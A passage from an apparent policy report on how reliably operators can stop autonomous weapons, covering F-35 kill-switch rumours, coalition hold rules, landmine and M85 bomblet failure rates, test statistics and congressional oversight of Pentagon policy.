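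Buyers of American weapons have had a similar worry about the US government. In early 2025 a rumour spread that the Pentagon could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold abroad. SOFX's *Pentagon Rejects F-35 ‘Kill Switch’ Fears as Allies Reassess Purchases* (2025) reports concerns in Germany, Portugal and Canada about American control of the aircraft.

The Pentagon's F-35 office denied the rumour that exported jets could be disabled remotely, saying on 18 March, "There is no kill switch" (Breaking Defense, 2025). TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* quotes the Belgian chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, who had "no indication" that remote disabling was possible. The Swiss defence department said that nobody could block the jets by interfering with their electronics, and that Switzerland needed no consent to use its weapons in its own defence. Fortune's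 *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025) reports that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, said it delivered all the infrastructure and data customers needed to sustain the aircraft.

Those who denied the rumour all had an interest in calming the public, since they were selling the jet or had chosen to buy it. But the rumour seems to have begun on social media without evidence, and the denials were specific. Dependence on support is the more serious concern. An analyst told Fortune that the F-35 needs constant upgrades, which the United States controls, and that delaying them could make a whole fleet inoperable. Vansina himself mentioned that the programme relies on spare parts circulating between countries.

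Withholding support cannot serve as an emergency stop, because a missing upgrade won't stop an aircraft that is attacking the wrong target today. Over several months, however, the loss of support could weaken an air force considerably. An exporter therefore has leverage over the buyer but cannot make the weapon any safer.

Weapons that stop working unless their permission is renewed could give exporters much faster control. If a drone needs a renewal every 45 seconds and the exporter's server issues it, the exporter can ground the drone in under a minute by withholding the next one. Buyers should insist on issuing the renewals themselves. An exporter might still reasonably want a way to disable drones that an enemy has captured. A software key that expires after a month would do this slowly, but it would give a buyer in a political dispute some time to respond.

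### When a coalition partner sees the mistake

Suppose two allied states, A and B, are guarding a harbour. The software on State A's armed uncrewed boat has classed an approaching launch as an attack boat and will fire in 40 seconds. An operator from State B can see through a surveillance drone that the launch is carrying harbour pilots, but the screen in front of State A's operator shows an ordinary engagement.

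If State B's operator has to go through both chains of command, the warning might take 15 seconds to reach State B's commander, another 20 to reach a liaison officer, 15 more to reach State A's commander and 10 more to reach the boat's operator. It would then arrive 20 seconds after the boat had fired.

A better rule would let State B's operator suspend the attack without switching off the boat:

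1. State B's operator marks the launch and sends a hold, with a picture and a short reason.
2. The boat stops its attack on the launch but can still fire at other targets.
3. State A's operator receives an alarm and decides whether to cancel the attack or resume it.
4. The boat doesn't resume by itself if State A's operator fails to answer.
5. Only State A can switch the boat off or restart it.

State B's operator can order a hold but not a full shutdown, because they may not know what else the boat is protecting. A mistaken hold also does far less harm than a mistaken shutdown. Suppose the wrong attack would do 100 units of harm (C), while a needless stop (D) would do 2 units if it is a hold and 50 if it is a shutdown. Under the earlier threshold for stopping, D / (C + D), State B's operator should send a hold whenever the chance that the attack is wrong exceeds about 2 per cent. The threshold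 for a shutdown would be about 33 per cent.

State B could misuse the rule to obstruct lawful attacks that its government dislikes, which would be the kind of veto Hegseth objected to. The main protection is State A's power to resume the attack. If its operator needs ten seconds to judge each hold, one malicious hold causes a ten-second delay. An enemy who captured State B's console could do more damage by sending 30 holds at once, which would occupy the operator for five minutes. A limit of three unanswered holds per console would reduce that to 30 seconds. Each console should also have its own key, so that State A can cut that console off, and both states should record every hold and its outcome.

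State A's operator might also start dismissing holds out of habit. The console could require the operator to open State B's picture before resuming, or to get a second person's agreement when there is time.

The rule would work badly for air defence. A gun with less than seven seconds to hit a missile can't hold fire for ten, so partners would have to identify their aircraft to it beforehand. The rule also depends on a working communications link. A British controller might have had time to send a hold to the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, but the battery's communications were poor and the message might never have arrived.

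Allies would need to agree before an operation on who may stop whose system, which NATO's governability principle doesn't specify. NSPM-11 doesn't forbid the United States to let an ally stop American systems, because an ally is neither a commercial entity nor an adversary, and a signed agreement could serve as the prior approval that the fact sheet mentions. When British, American and Australian soldiers flew swarms together on Salisbury Plain, their countries had to agree in advance on what a swarm could do. They could add a hold to such an agreement.

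Some governments will still refuse to let a foreign operator interrupt their weapons. They could accept a weaker version, in which State B's message sounds an alarm and displays the picture but doesn't suspend the attack. An alert operator would probably stop the boat within the 40 seconds available, but if the operator were away from the console, the boat would fire on the pilots.

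## Setting a reliability figure and testing against it

Authority to stop a system is of little use if the stop doesn't work. The Pentagon's AI principles, NATO's governability principle and the Political Declaration don't specify how often it has to work. Older rules for mines and missiles are more exact, and some of those weapons have field records that can be compared with their promised reliability.

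### Mines that have to disarm themselves

The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines forbids states to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they miss. These rules work like the expiring permission for drone swarms.

The convention sets a time limit for unanchored mines but no acceptable failure rate or test requirement. Read literally, it requires the disarming mechanism to work in every mine, but a navy could have claimed to comply without ever testing that mechanism in seawater. A legal study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, concludes that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907, although it has influenced customary law. The convention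 effectively excludes modern influence mines, which react to a ship without touching it.

The United Nations' *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), a landmine treaty under the same convention as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, does set limits on failure rates. The limits apply to anti-personnel mines that forces scatter from aircraft or artillery, or lay outside a marked and guarded area. At least 90 per cent of activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

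The 120-day limit relies on a backup, self-deactivation, in which the mine loses something it can't work without, such as the charge in its battery. If one mine in ten fails to destroy itself, the backup may fail in only one in 100 of those:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

A battery runs down without a signal, a decision or a moving part, so this backup should share few weaknesses with the self-destruct device. But the backup can leave a mine dangerous for up to four months.

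The Pentagon has claimed much better figures for its own mines, with 99.99 per cent self-destructing and more than 99.999 per cent self-deactivating, according to *Military Operations* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. US forces used about 118,000 of these mines in the 1991 Gulf War. *Lessons learned using landmines in war with Iraq*, by the watchdog group POGO, says about 12 should have been left over at the claimed self-destruct rate. A contractor that cleared one of seven sectors in Kuwait reported 1,977.

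The Department of Defense rejected the contractor's data, pointing out that it included 746 duds of one artillery-fired antitank mine when US forces had fired only 432. This is good evidence that the count was unreliable, but not that the claimed rate was right. Even without those 746, the contractor had reported more than 1,200 duds in a single sector, about 100 times the number expected from the whole war. GAO noted that the Department had supplied no alternative data.

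According to GAO, higher-than-expected malfunction rates also made some commanders reluctant to use mines in areas their own troops might later have to cross. Officers who distrust a drone's stop function might likewise refuse to fly it near friendly forces.

### The M85 in Lebanon

The M85 is an Israeli-designed bomblet, scattered 49 at a time by an artillery shell. It has an impact fuze and a self-destruct device in case the fuze fails. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) compared the bomblet's test results with the unexploded M85s left in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war.

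The manufacturer and several governments had claimed that fewer than 1 per cent of the bomblets would fail. British commanders in Iraq in 2003 had assumed a failure rate of 0.74 per cent. In Lebanon, the researchers found enough evidence for a firm estimate at three sites, where the rates were at least 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent.

These estimates have weaknesses. Israel had not released its firing data, so the researchers had to infer the number of shells from the remains. They could also study only sites where somebody had already found duds, so the sample could not include strikes that left none. A clearance organisation estimated a failure rate of 1.5 to 3 per cent at another site, though before a full search. But the researchers excluded shells that had opened wrongly, and including them would have raised the failure rates. At a fourth site, about 20 duds lay within an area 50 metres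 square. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, some 40 shells would have had to land on the same spot to leave that many duds, and nothing on the ground suggested so many shells.

Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that supports a ban on cluster munitions, and Norway's foreign ministry paid for the research. But Dullum was chief scientist at the country's defence research establishment, and the Norwegian army's own tests had already produced a figure above 1 per cent.

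Those tests are one of the few published trials of a weapon's built-in means of making itself harmless. In 2006 the army fired 192 shells, containing 9,408 bomblets, at a flat field of sand and gravel, where sensors recorded every explosion. There were 104 duds, or 1.11 per cent. But the trial tested the self-destruct device only 35 times, because the impact fuze nearly always worked on the hard ground. The device worked in 26 of those 35 cases, or 74 per cent. With so few tries, the true rate could easily be as low as 60 per cent.

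The other 95 duds had never armed, and the device can't work on an unarmed bomblet. It dealt with only 26 of the 130 bomblets that the impact fuze left unexploded, or one in five. Without the device, the failure rate would have been 1.38 per cent instead of 1.11. A buyer who saw only the overall figure might have credited the device with a result that came almost entirely from the impact fuze.

Different conditions probably explain much of the gap between Norway and Lebanon. In the test, the failure rate was 0.92 per cent with a smaller propellant charge and 1.47 per cent with a larger one. A larger charge makes the shell spin faster, which strains the bomblets, and guns longer than Norway's can fire shells at even higher speeds. Soft ground and vegetation cushion the impact, and the bomblets in Lebanon were six or seven years older than those in the test. King and colleagues nevertheless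 considered the conditions in Lebanon favourable because the ground was mostly hard, the weather was good and the gun crews were professional, so they expected worse results elsewhere.

Some sources gave an even lower figure for the M85, a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 per cent, by counting only duds that had armed. Norwegian researchers tested unarmed duds by putting them in a cement mixer for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough transport. Of 93 M85s, 18 exploded, although the institute that designed the test had expected none to. For a drone that lands after a stop, a programme should check that the warhead stays safe when someone throws the wreck onto a lorry.

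The US Army's older M42 and M46 bomblets have the same problem as the M85. According to GAO, the Army required them to have a dud rate of 5 per cent or less and checked this by test-firing a sample from each production lot. Based on its clearance work, Norwegian People's Aid thinks at least 20 per cent is more realistic (*NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*).

### A treaty without a percentage

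During negotiations on the Convention on Cluster Munitions, some states wanted to exempt bomblets with a self-destruct device or a failure rate below 1 per cent. The treaty, adopted in 2008, sets no maximum failure rate. It exempts a weapon only if the weapon has fewer than ten submunitions, each of which weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic means of deactivating itself. Norwegian People's Aid's *Record clearance of cluster munitions achieved* describes the M85 study as pivotal in those negotiations.

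An inspector can check a list of features by taking a weapon apart, without arguing about which test conditions are realistic. But a weapon could have every feature and still fail often. A percentage can look precise while depending on unstated conditions. A requirement for a stop function should probably specify both features, such as a firing-circuit relay with its own power supply, and a success rate measured under named conditions.

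A low failure rate can also mean many failures when many weapons are used. In its *Notice of Re-release* for the M85 study, Norwegian People's Aid argues that even a 1 per cent failure rate would have left roughly 40,000 duds in Lebanon. Likewise, if each drone in a swarm of 200 obeys a stop command 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least one will keep flying in nearly one of every five attempts to stop the swarm.

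### How test ranges reach 99.9 per cent

US test ranges require missiles and drones to carry a flight termination system, which ends the flight if the vehicle strays. Under the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), the system must have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 with 95 per cent confidence. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) set the same figure for commercial space launches, and required the calculation to allow for storage, transport, handling and maintenance.

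Test ranges do not destroy thousands of missiles to prove the 0.999 reliability figure. Under the standard, a programme is considered to meet it by following the design rules, testing the components thoroughly and checking the entire system before flight. The figure is therefore mainly an engineering judgement based on long experience with similar equipment, not a direct measurement.

Under the design rules, no single failure may disable the termination system or set it off in a way that creates an unacceptable danger to people. The system's duplicate halves each need their own power source and should sit as far apart as possible so that one explosion or fire doesn't disable both. For a remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot, the termination system must be independent of the ordinary control link and take priority over it. If an aircraft that flies itself loses its dedicated termination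 link, it must stay within the area the range has evacuated.

A weapons programme could copy most of these rules, but it would find the 0.999 reliability figure harder to match. A range has evacuated ground and no enemy jamming, and it can accept a crash as a safe result. The figure also covers only the equipment, not the safety officer, who must notice that the missile has strayed and decide to end the flight.

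Software is harder to cover than wiring or batteries. The range standard has a separate appendix on it, with its own documents and independent checks. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2025 guidance on launch safety systems with a lower reliability requirement does not cover their software (Federal Register, 2025).

### How many trials a figure needs

If a stop works with probability R each time, the chance that it works n times in a row is R multiplied by itself n times. For 95 per cent confidence, a programme needs a run of successes so long that a stop with exactly the target reliability would achieve it no more than 5 per cent of the time:

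Rⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln R

For 99 per cent reliability, n is 299. For 99.9 per cent it is 2,995, and for the 99.99 per cent that the Pentagon claimed for its mines it is nearly 30,000. As a quick approximation, n is three divided by the failure rate the programme will accept.

Each failure makes the test longer. King and colleagues calculated the totals:

| Reliability to show, with 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures | Three failures |
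|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 99 trials | 157 | 208 | 257 |
| 99% | 299 trials | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 trials | 4,742 | 6,294 | 7,752 |

A programme should choose the number of trials and permitted failures before it starts. Suppose it plans 299 trials with no failures permitted, has one failure, and then decides to continue to 473. A stop that is only 99 per cent reliable has a 5 per cent chance of passing the original test. Allowing the test to be extended after one failure raises this to about 7.5 per cent, and further extensions would raise it again.

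A stop also has to be much more reliable than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that is exactly 99.9 per cent reliable would get through 2,995 trials without a failure only one time in 20. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it could fail no more than about once in 28,000 attempts. Managers may therefore prefer to set a lower target that they can demonstrate, instead of asserting a higher one that they can't.

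Testing each layer separately can require far fewer trials. Showing directly that no more than one landmine in 1,000 remains active would take 2,995 trials. Showing that self-destruction works 90 per cent of the time takes 29, and showing that the backup works 99 per cent of the time takes 299, for a total of 328. This works only if testers try the backup on mines whose self-destruct device has failed, because whatever broke the device might also have broken the backup. Confidence in the combined result is also lower, at about 90 per cent in the worst case.

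Running more trials doesn't make up for testing under the wrong conditions. Suppose a drone's stop function always works without jamming but works only half the time with it, and one real mission in ten involves jamming. If testers never switch on a jammer, the stop function will pass 299 trials, or 2,995, without a failure, even though its reliability in use will be 95 per cent.

### From the switch to the whole stop

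For the gun that mistakes a friendly transport aircraft for an enemy, suppose that the crew detects the problem with probability 0.95, decides to stop with probability 0.90 and gets the command through with probability 0.95. The gun then obeys with probability 0.999 and always reaches a safe state. (The figures are invented.) The chance that the whole stop succeeds is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.999 × 1 ≈ 0.81

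Nearly one stop in five fails, although the switch fails only once in 1,000 attempts. A switch that stopped the gun every time would raise the overall success rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Halving the crew's decision failures would raise it by more than four points, and also halving the failures in detection and transmission would bring it to about 90%.

An independent safeguard can help more than any of these changes. If an automatic limit on the gun's direction of fire prevented half the attacks that the crew failed to stop, about 91 per cent of wrong attacks would end in time.

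A commander needs to know the result for the whole chain, and a programme can measure it with fewer trials than it needs for the switch. If a crew and gun stop correctly in 243 of 300 realistic trials (81 per cent), the true figure probably lies between about 77 and 85 per cent. That range is narrow enough to show that the crew needs a better display, but far too wide to certify a relay.

### Choosing the figure

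The reliability a stop needs depends on how often operators use it and what happens when it fails. Suppose a fleet flies 10,000 missions a year and one in 1,000 goes wrong, so operators need to stop ten. If the stop works with a probability of 0.81, about two of those ten missions will continue each year. At 0.99, one will continue every ten years on average. A success rate of 0.81 may be acceptable if a failure means that a surveillance drone strays over empty sea, but if it means that a missile hits a ferry, the programme should either improve the stop or reduce the number of missions that need it.

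A single figure isn't enough, because a stop that works every time may also trigger when nothing is wrong. The range standard deals with both dangers, since it restricts failures that would set the system off as well as failures that would disable it. A weapons programme should also set a time limit and list the conditions. For the airfield gun, a requirement might read like this:

> Within half a second of the operator ordering a stop, the gun must be unable to fire. This must hold for at least 99 per cent of stop orders, with 95 per cent confidence, in every operating mode and under the listed levels of jamming. The gun must stop needlessly on no more than one watch in 200.

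This requirement covers the link, the gun and part of the safe state. The crew's detection and decisions need a separate requirement with its own time limit, because a contractor can't guarantee how well a tired operator will think.

### A test programme

It makes sense to start with simulation, because it is cheap and harmless. Engineers can run 100,000 simulated missions with different weather, aircraft and enemy decoys, and see in which ones the monitor fails to detect a mistake. They can use the results to find gaps in the logic and choose which situations to try with real equipment. Simulation can't show how a worn brake or a real radio behaves, so testers should repeat some of the simulated cases on the actual gun and compare the stopping times. The X-62 flights, for example, revealed that the software's model didn't quite match the real controls.

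In fault injection, testers cause faults on purpose. They might freeze the gun's main computer while it is tracking a target, feed it a false position, cut one of two power supplies, load the wrong security key, or restart the software halfway through a stop. The Norwegian trials show why this method is useful. They needed 9,408 bomblets to get 35 tests of the self-destruct device, whereas disabling the impact fuze beforehand would have tested it on every bomblet that armed. Likewise, if a gun's software doesn't fail during a trial, testers can't tell whether the separate cut-off works.

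Fault injection shows which faults the stop survives, and usually reveals a few that make it fail. It doesn't give a failure rate, because testers choose the faults, and an enemy or a wet winter may cause others. But a single fault that disables both the gun's software and its stop is enough to justify a redesign, whatever the rate.

Jamming trials come next, since they need a range, radios and permission to transmit. Testers increase the jammer's power in steps and send stop commands at each step, which produces a curve rather than a pass or fail. A drone might receive every command at five kilometres from the operator, nine in ten at ten kilometres and hardly any at 15. Commanders can use the curve to decide where to fly. The trials should continue after the link is lost, to check that each drone then behaves as its designers promised and that permissions expire on time.

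Operators should be tested when they are tired, because many real operators are. The best time is late in a real watch, with the ordinary crew and no warning. Testers insert a plausible mistake into the display, such as a transport aircraft labelled as hostile, while a hidden cut-off stops the gun from firing. They record whether the crew notices, what it decides and how long each step takes. They should also insert correctly labelled threats, since a crew that stopped everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Supervision experiments in driving simulators suggest that the slowest people matter more than the average.

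These trials are expensive, and they contain less information than their number suggests. Suppose 30 crews each do ten trials. Crews differ in training and habits, so ten results from one crew tell testers less than ten results from ten crews. If the correlation between results from the same crew is 0.1, the 300 trials are worth about

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 158

independent ones. Using more crews for fewer trials each would be better, though harder to schedule.

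Every change to the software calls for retesting, which Directive 3000.09 already requires for critical safety features. How much to repeat depends on what the change could affect. Retraining the image-recognition software may unpredictably change which mistakes it makes, so engineers need to repeat the detection trials. Tests of a relay remain valid if it contains no software and receives no commands from the software that changed. A programme that updates its software every month can't repeat 2,995 physical trials of the stop each time, so it has a practical reason to keep the stop separate from that software and unchanged.

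The range standard also requires a programme to qualify a component again if flight data show that it faces harsher conditions than its designers predicted. A weapons programme could apply the same rule to jamming, so that a new enemy jammer would require new trials even if nobody had changed the drone.

### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

These tests produce very different kinds of evidence, and no formula can combine a list of survived faults with a jamming curve. An assurance case combines the evidence in an argument. It divides a main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each.

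For the gun, the main claim might be that a trained crew can stop a mistaken engagement before the gun fires in at least 80 per cent of cases, when the target is more than 20 seconds away. The five steps provide the smaller claims:

| Claim | Main evidence | Assumption that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The crew or monitor detects the mistake | Simulation, then trials with tired crews | The inserted mistakes resemble real ones |
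| The crew decides to stop | Trials with tired crews | Crews behave the same under real attack |
| The command reaches the gun | Jamming trials | The enemy has no stronger jammer |
| The gun obeys | Repeated physical trials and fault injection | The fielded gun matches the one tested |
| The gun ends up safe | Fault injection, and inspection after each stop | Nobody rearms it by mistake |

The column of assumptions is often the most useful part. An assurance case for the M85 would have cited 9,408 bomblets as evidence for a failure rate of about 1 per cent. A reviewer who asked what this assumed would have had to record that soldiers would fire at flat gravel, using Norwegian guns and bomblets less than ten years old. It would then have been fairly obvious that the evidence didn't support the same failure rate in olive groves.

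An assurance case can still mislead. The people who write it usually want the weapon to pass, and a long, orderly document may persuade a busy official who hasn't checked the links between its parts. A good remedy is to pay someone outside the programme to look for the argument's weakest point and record what they find. The senior officials who review autonomous weapons could then read those findings first.

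### US guidance and the test office

The Pentagon's December 2024 manual, DoDM 5000.101, covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, in which ordinary troops use a system under realistic conditions. Its February 2025 guidebook covers the tests that engineers run during development. Neither appears to set a general figure for how often a stop must work, so each programme has to choose and justify its own.

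The Responsible AI Toolkit, which the Department's Chief Digital and AI Office released in November 2023, is meant to help teams apply the AI principles to their projects. It guides them through questions about risks and suggests tools for dealing with the answers. The toolkit was voluntary, and its status has been less certain since the Department changed its AI policy in early 2026. No public order seems to have withdrawn it or made it compulsory. A programme can still use its questions, but answering one about deactivation is much easier than demonstrating that a system can be stopped under jamming.

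Fewer people are now available to check the demonstrations. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational testing across the Department and reports to Congress, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The Department expected to save more than $300 million a year and regarded some of the office's work as duplication. The armed services still run their own operational tests, but a service eager to field a weapon has less reason than an outsider to insist on testing it against a stronger jammer or with a more tired crew.

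The history of the M85 suggests that outside pressure matters. For years, the Norwegian government accepted that its cluster munitions failed less than 1 per cent of the time. It ordered the large trial of 2006 only after the media reported that British bomblets of the same type had a failure rate of 2.3 per cent at a Norwegian range, and that Norway's own had a rate of 2.04 per cent. If a weapons programme can no longer count on close attention from the central test office, it could create some of that pressure itself by letting testers from another service choose the conditions for the final trials.

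## Showing the capability to legislators, allies and adversaries

A programme that has tested its ability to disengage or deactivate a weapon still has to convince people who weren't at the tests. Legislators want to know whether the armed forces have kept their promise, and allies want to know whether the weapon is safe near their own troops and towns. An adversary may have only minutes to work out whether a drone crossing its border is attacking or has gone astray. The same evidence won't suit all of them, since jamming test results that reassure a committee in a closed session would help an enemy build a better jammer.

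### What Congress learns by law

Three US laws require the Pentagon to report to the congressional defence committees on autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). The oldest took effect on 22 December 2023 (*FY2024 NDAA, Section 251*, 2023, in AGORA's database of AI legislation). The table also includes the main proposal that has not become law.

| Subject | Status in December 2026 | What the Pentagon must provide | Deadline |
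|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to Directive 3000.09 | Law | A briefing on the change and the reasons for it | 30 days after the change |
| Approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Law | A report, which since the fiscal 2026 act must also cover legal reviews | 31 December each year, from 2025 to 2029 |
| Waivers of the senior reviews | Law | A written notice with the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration | 30 days after the waiver |
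| Means of termination, targeting records and an incident repository | Senate committee bill | Nothing yet | None |

A committee can learn from these documents that officials have approved a weapon, waived its review or changed the rules. None of the three laws appears to require the Pentagon to report how often operators can stop the weapon. The notices also arrive after the fact, so a weapon fielded under a waiver could be in combat for a month before Congress hears of it. Weapons exempt from senior review, as the airfield gun probably would be, need no waiver, so Congress receives no waiver notice for them.

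Secrecy is a poor reason for keeping test results from these committees. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* requires a waiver notice to be unclassified but allows a classified annex, and AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* does the same for the annual report. The first annual report was due by the end of 2025, according to DefenseScoop (2024), but no public version seems to have appeared.

The committees may already know more than the public about the update to Directive 3000.09 that the White House ordered. If the Pentagon quietly revised the directive by the 3 September deadline, it had to brief them by 3 October, but it had no such duty if it missed the deadline. Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May that the policy "absolutely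 needs updating" and that he expected it to change more often. More frequent changes would mean more briefings, though each would come too late to influence the change.

According to Arms Control Today, the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require systems to include methods for intervention or termination and a fail-safe mechanism for manual control. It would also require records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets, and a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository would be especially useful because accident inquiries can't show how often operators stop a weapon in time. The House version covers many of the same issues but leaves more to the Pentagon.

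The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, but a Senate motion to move towards debate failed and the Senate has not returned to the bill, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Both bills expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, and Democrats, who won both chambers in November, would then start again. The Senate committee's termination language is largely based on a bill co-written by Jack Reed, who is in line to chair the committee, so the idea has a good chance of returning. Senators Adam Schiff and Mark Kelly introduced separate bills in June, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* and *S. 4682*, but neither is law.

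### Senator Gallego's questions

Senator Ruben Gallego tried to get answers without new legislation. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June 2026, published by the Office of Senator Gallego (2026), he warned that a hurried rewrite of the directive could weaken procedures that ensure weapons "allow for termination". He asked for answers to six questions by 26 June:

1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, including attacks based on an AI system's target recommendations?
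2. Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American access to allied territory?
3. How is it balancing rapid adoption against the risk that an adversary will manipulate a weapon into causing such an incident?
4. What protects civilians in host countries?
5. Have allies received briefings on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, and how often?
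6. Who is working on civilian harm from these weapons, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group have its own staff for it?

No reply appears to have been public by early December. One senator can't compel an answer by letter, and even a full reply might have revealed little about the off switch, because Gallego didn't ask how quickly or how often operators can stop a weapon.

A committee could ask for a short annual report on each weapon, listing the number of stop trials, the conditions, the failures, and how often operators had stopped the weapon in real use. A live demonstration would be more memorable but would prove less. If a gun stops 20 times out of 20 in front of visiting members, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in seven, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That estimate also applies only to a rested crew on a day the Pentagon picked. The demonstration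 would be better evidence if the Government Accountability Office chose the faults and the time.

### A public inquiry in the House of Lords

In Britain, a House of Lords committee held a public inquiry into AI in weapons. It took evidence from officials, engineers, lawyers and campaigners, and published *Proceed with Caution* in December 2023. Ministers conventionally reply to such reports in writing, and in their February 2024 reply they declined the committee's request to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon. Without a definition, if a member of Parliament asks how many such weapons the forces have and how many an operator can stop, the answer may depend on what the ministry chooses to count.

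Under the British practice, anyone can read the reply. But select committees don't normally see classified test results, so a minister can promise human control without disclosing how often a system failed to stop in tests. The American defence committees can receive such results, although the public may never learn what they contain.

### NATO certificates and shared trials

An ally needs more specific assurance than a legislator, because its soldiers may be near the weapon. In February 2023, NATO's Data and AI Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which it hoped to finish that year. The standard was meant to help companies and institutions show that new projects comply with international law and NATO's values. There seems to be no public example of the board certifying that a particular weapon's stop function works.

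A certificate of good practice might show that a team had assessed the risks and kept proper records. But a commander deciding whether to send helicopters past an ally's gun would need a certificate that listed the software version, the radio network and the jamming used in the tests.

Frequent updates make such a certificate hard to keep current. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) points out that testing and checking an AI model can take longer than producing the next version. If certification takes 90 days and the developer retrains the model every 30, each new certificate describes software that is three versions old. Certifying a simple, separate stop on its own would avoid much of this problem.

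An ally can test the stop function for itself in shared trials. British, American and Australian teams exchanged AI models at a trial in Upavon, England, in April 2023, and retrained some of them while drones were flying. Later that year, in South Australia, the same countries exposed robotic ground vehicles to jamming and to attacks on their navigation. An ally attending such a trial could ask to send stop commands from its own console whenever it chose. It could also pick the vehicle at random from the fleet, in case one had been specially prepared for the test.

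The owner can run the trial without handing over source code or permanent keys, by loading a temporary key and deleting it afterwards. The results will still reveal something about how the weapon performs under jamming, which is a reason to share them only with allies that would fight alongside the weapon.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Governments also offer legal reviews as reassurance. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party, but Wood and Hamilton note that it has conducted reviews as a matter of policy since 1974.

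An Article 36 legal review is weak evidence that a weapon has an off switch, because the lawyers are deciding whether soldiers could use the weapon lawfully. An artillery shell can pass even though nobody can call it back. But the lawyers may approve an autonomous weapon only on the condition that an operator can stop it. For example, they might allow its use near a port only if an operator can break off an attack within ten seconds. An ally would learn a good deal from that condition and the test results behind it. Governments rarely publish whole reviews, and Article 36 doesn't require them to, but they could share the conditions without the rest of the legal advice.

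Wood and Hamilton want defence companies to have in-house legal and operational advisers, whom they could consult during development at their discretion. These advisers might persuade engineers to include a way to stop the weapon while the design is still cheap to change. Their advice would be less useful for convincing an ally, and someone else should do the final check, because an adviser who helped design the weapon has some reason to think well of it.

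### What a host country needs to know

A country that lets American forces use its bases takes on some of the risk without controlling the weapons. Gallego warned that an accident involving the host country's civilians could cost the United States its access, basing or overflight rights. This gives an adversary a motive to cause one. For example, it might feed a patrol drone false navigation signals to crash it into a village, hoping that the host government will expel the Americans.

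The host therefore needs to know where drones go when they lose their link, who can ground them at any hour, and how long that takes. It can check much of this without seeing secret equipment. The Americans could switch off the link to an unarmed drone during an exercise while the host's air-traffic controllers watch on their own radar where it lands. Host officials could also telephone the duty officer unannounced once a month and time the response. Neither test would show how the drone behaves under strong enemy jamming, and the owner would probably not want to demonstrate that in public.

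### Why adversaries are harder to convince

Suppose a surveillance drone strays across a tense border. Its owner wants the neighbour to believe that the flight is a mistake and that an operator is about to end it. But the owner also wants the neighbour to believe that nobody else can stop the drone, so it is reluctant to explain how the operator would do so.

Some details are safer to reveal than others. A well-designed authentication method stays secure even if an enemy knows how it works, as long as the keys are secret. The radio frequency is more sensitive because knowing it helps an enemy jam the link. Revealing how drones behave after losing contact can also help an enemy, since a rival who knows that they go home after five minutes knows how long to jam them.

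Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't see which software a drone is running, and a crew can change it soon after an inspector leaves. Inspectors also can't always determine what kind of weapon they are looking at, because, as Tan notes, some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. An inspector who took one apart might find that it could choose its own targets, and would have to trust the owner's assurance that crews don't use it that way.

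A demonstration shows that a government can stop its drone, but not that it will. It may even prefer to leave a rival in doubt about whether it can recall an attack, as a warning against provoking one. Proof of a reliable stop also affects how the rival interprets a drone that keeps going. Let a be the chance that a crossing is deliberate and R the chance that the owner stops a stray drone in time. If drones on deliberate missions never turn back, then for a drone that continues:

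chance that the crossing is deliberate = a / (a + (1 − a) × (1 − R))

If one crossing in ten is deliberate and the stop works half the time, a drone that continues has an 18 per cent chance of being on a deliberate mission. If the stop works 99 per cent of the time, the chance is 92 per cent. A government that convinces its rival that its off switch is reliable can therefore no longer easily blame a malfunction, even when one occurred. But it will need that excuse far less often, because only one stray drone in 100 will continue instead of one in two.

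### Policies, exercises and sealed logs

A government can easily publish a policy, but a rival can't tell whether the policy is current. The only public edition of US targeting doctrine dates from 2018, NDTV reports, although the Pentagon revised it in 2024 and again in April 2026. A published rule still has some value, because a government that openly breaks it may damage its relations with other countries.

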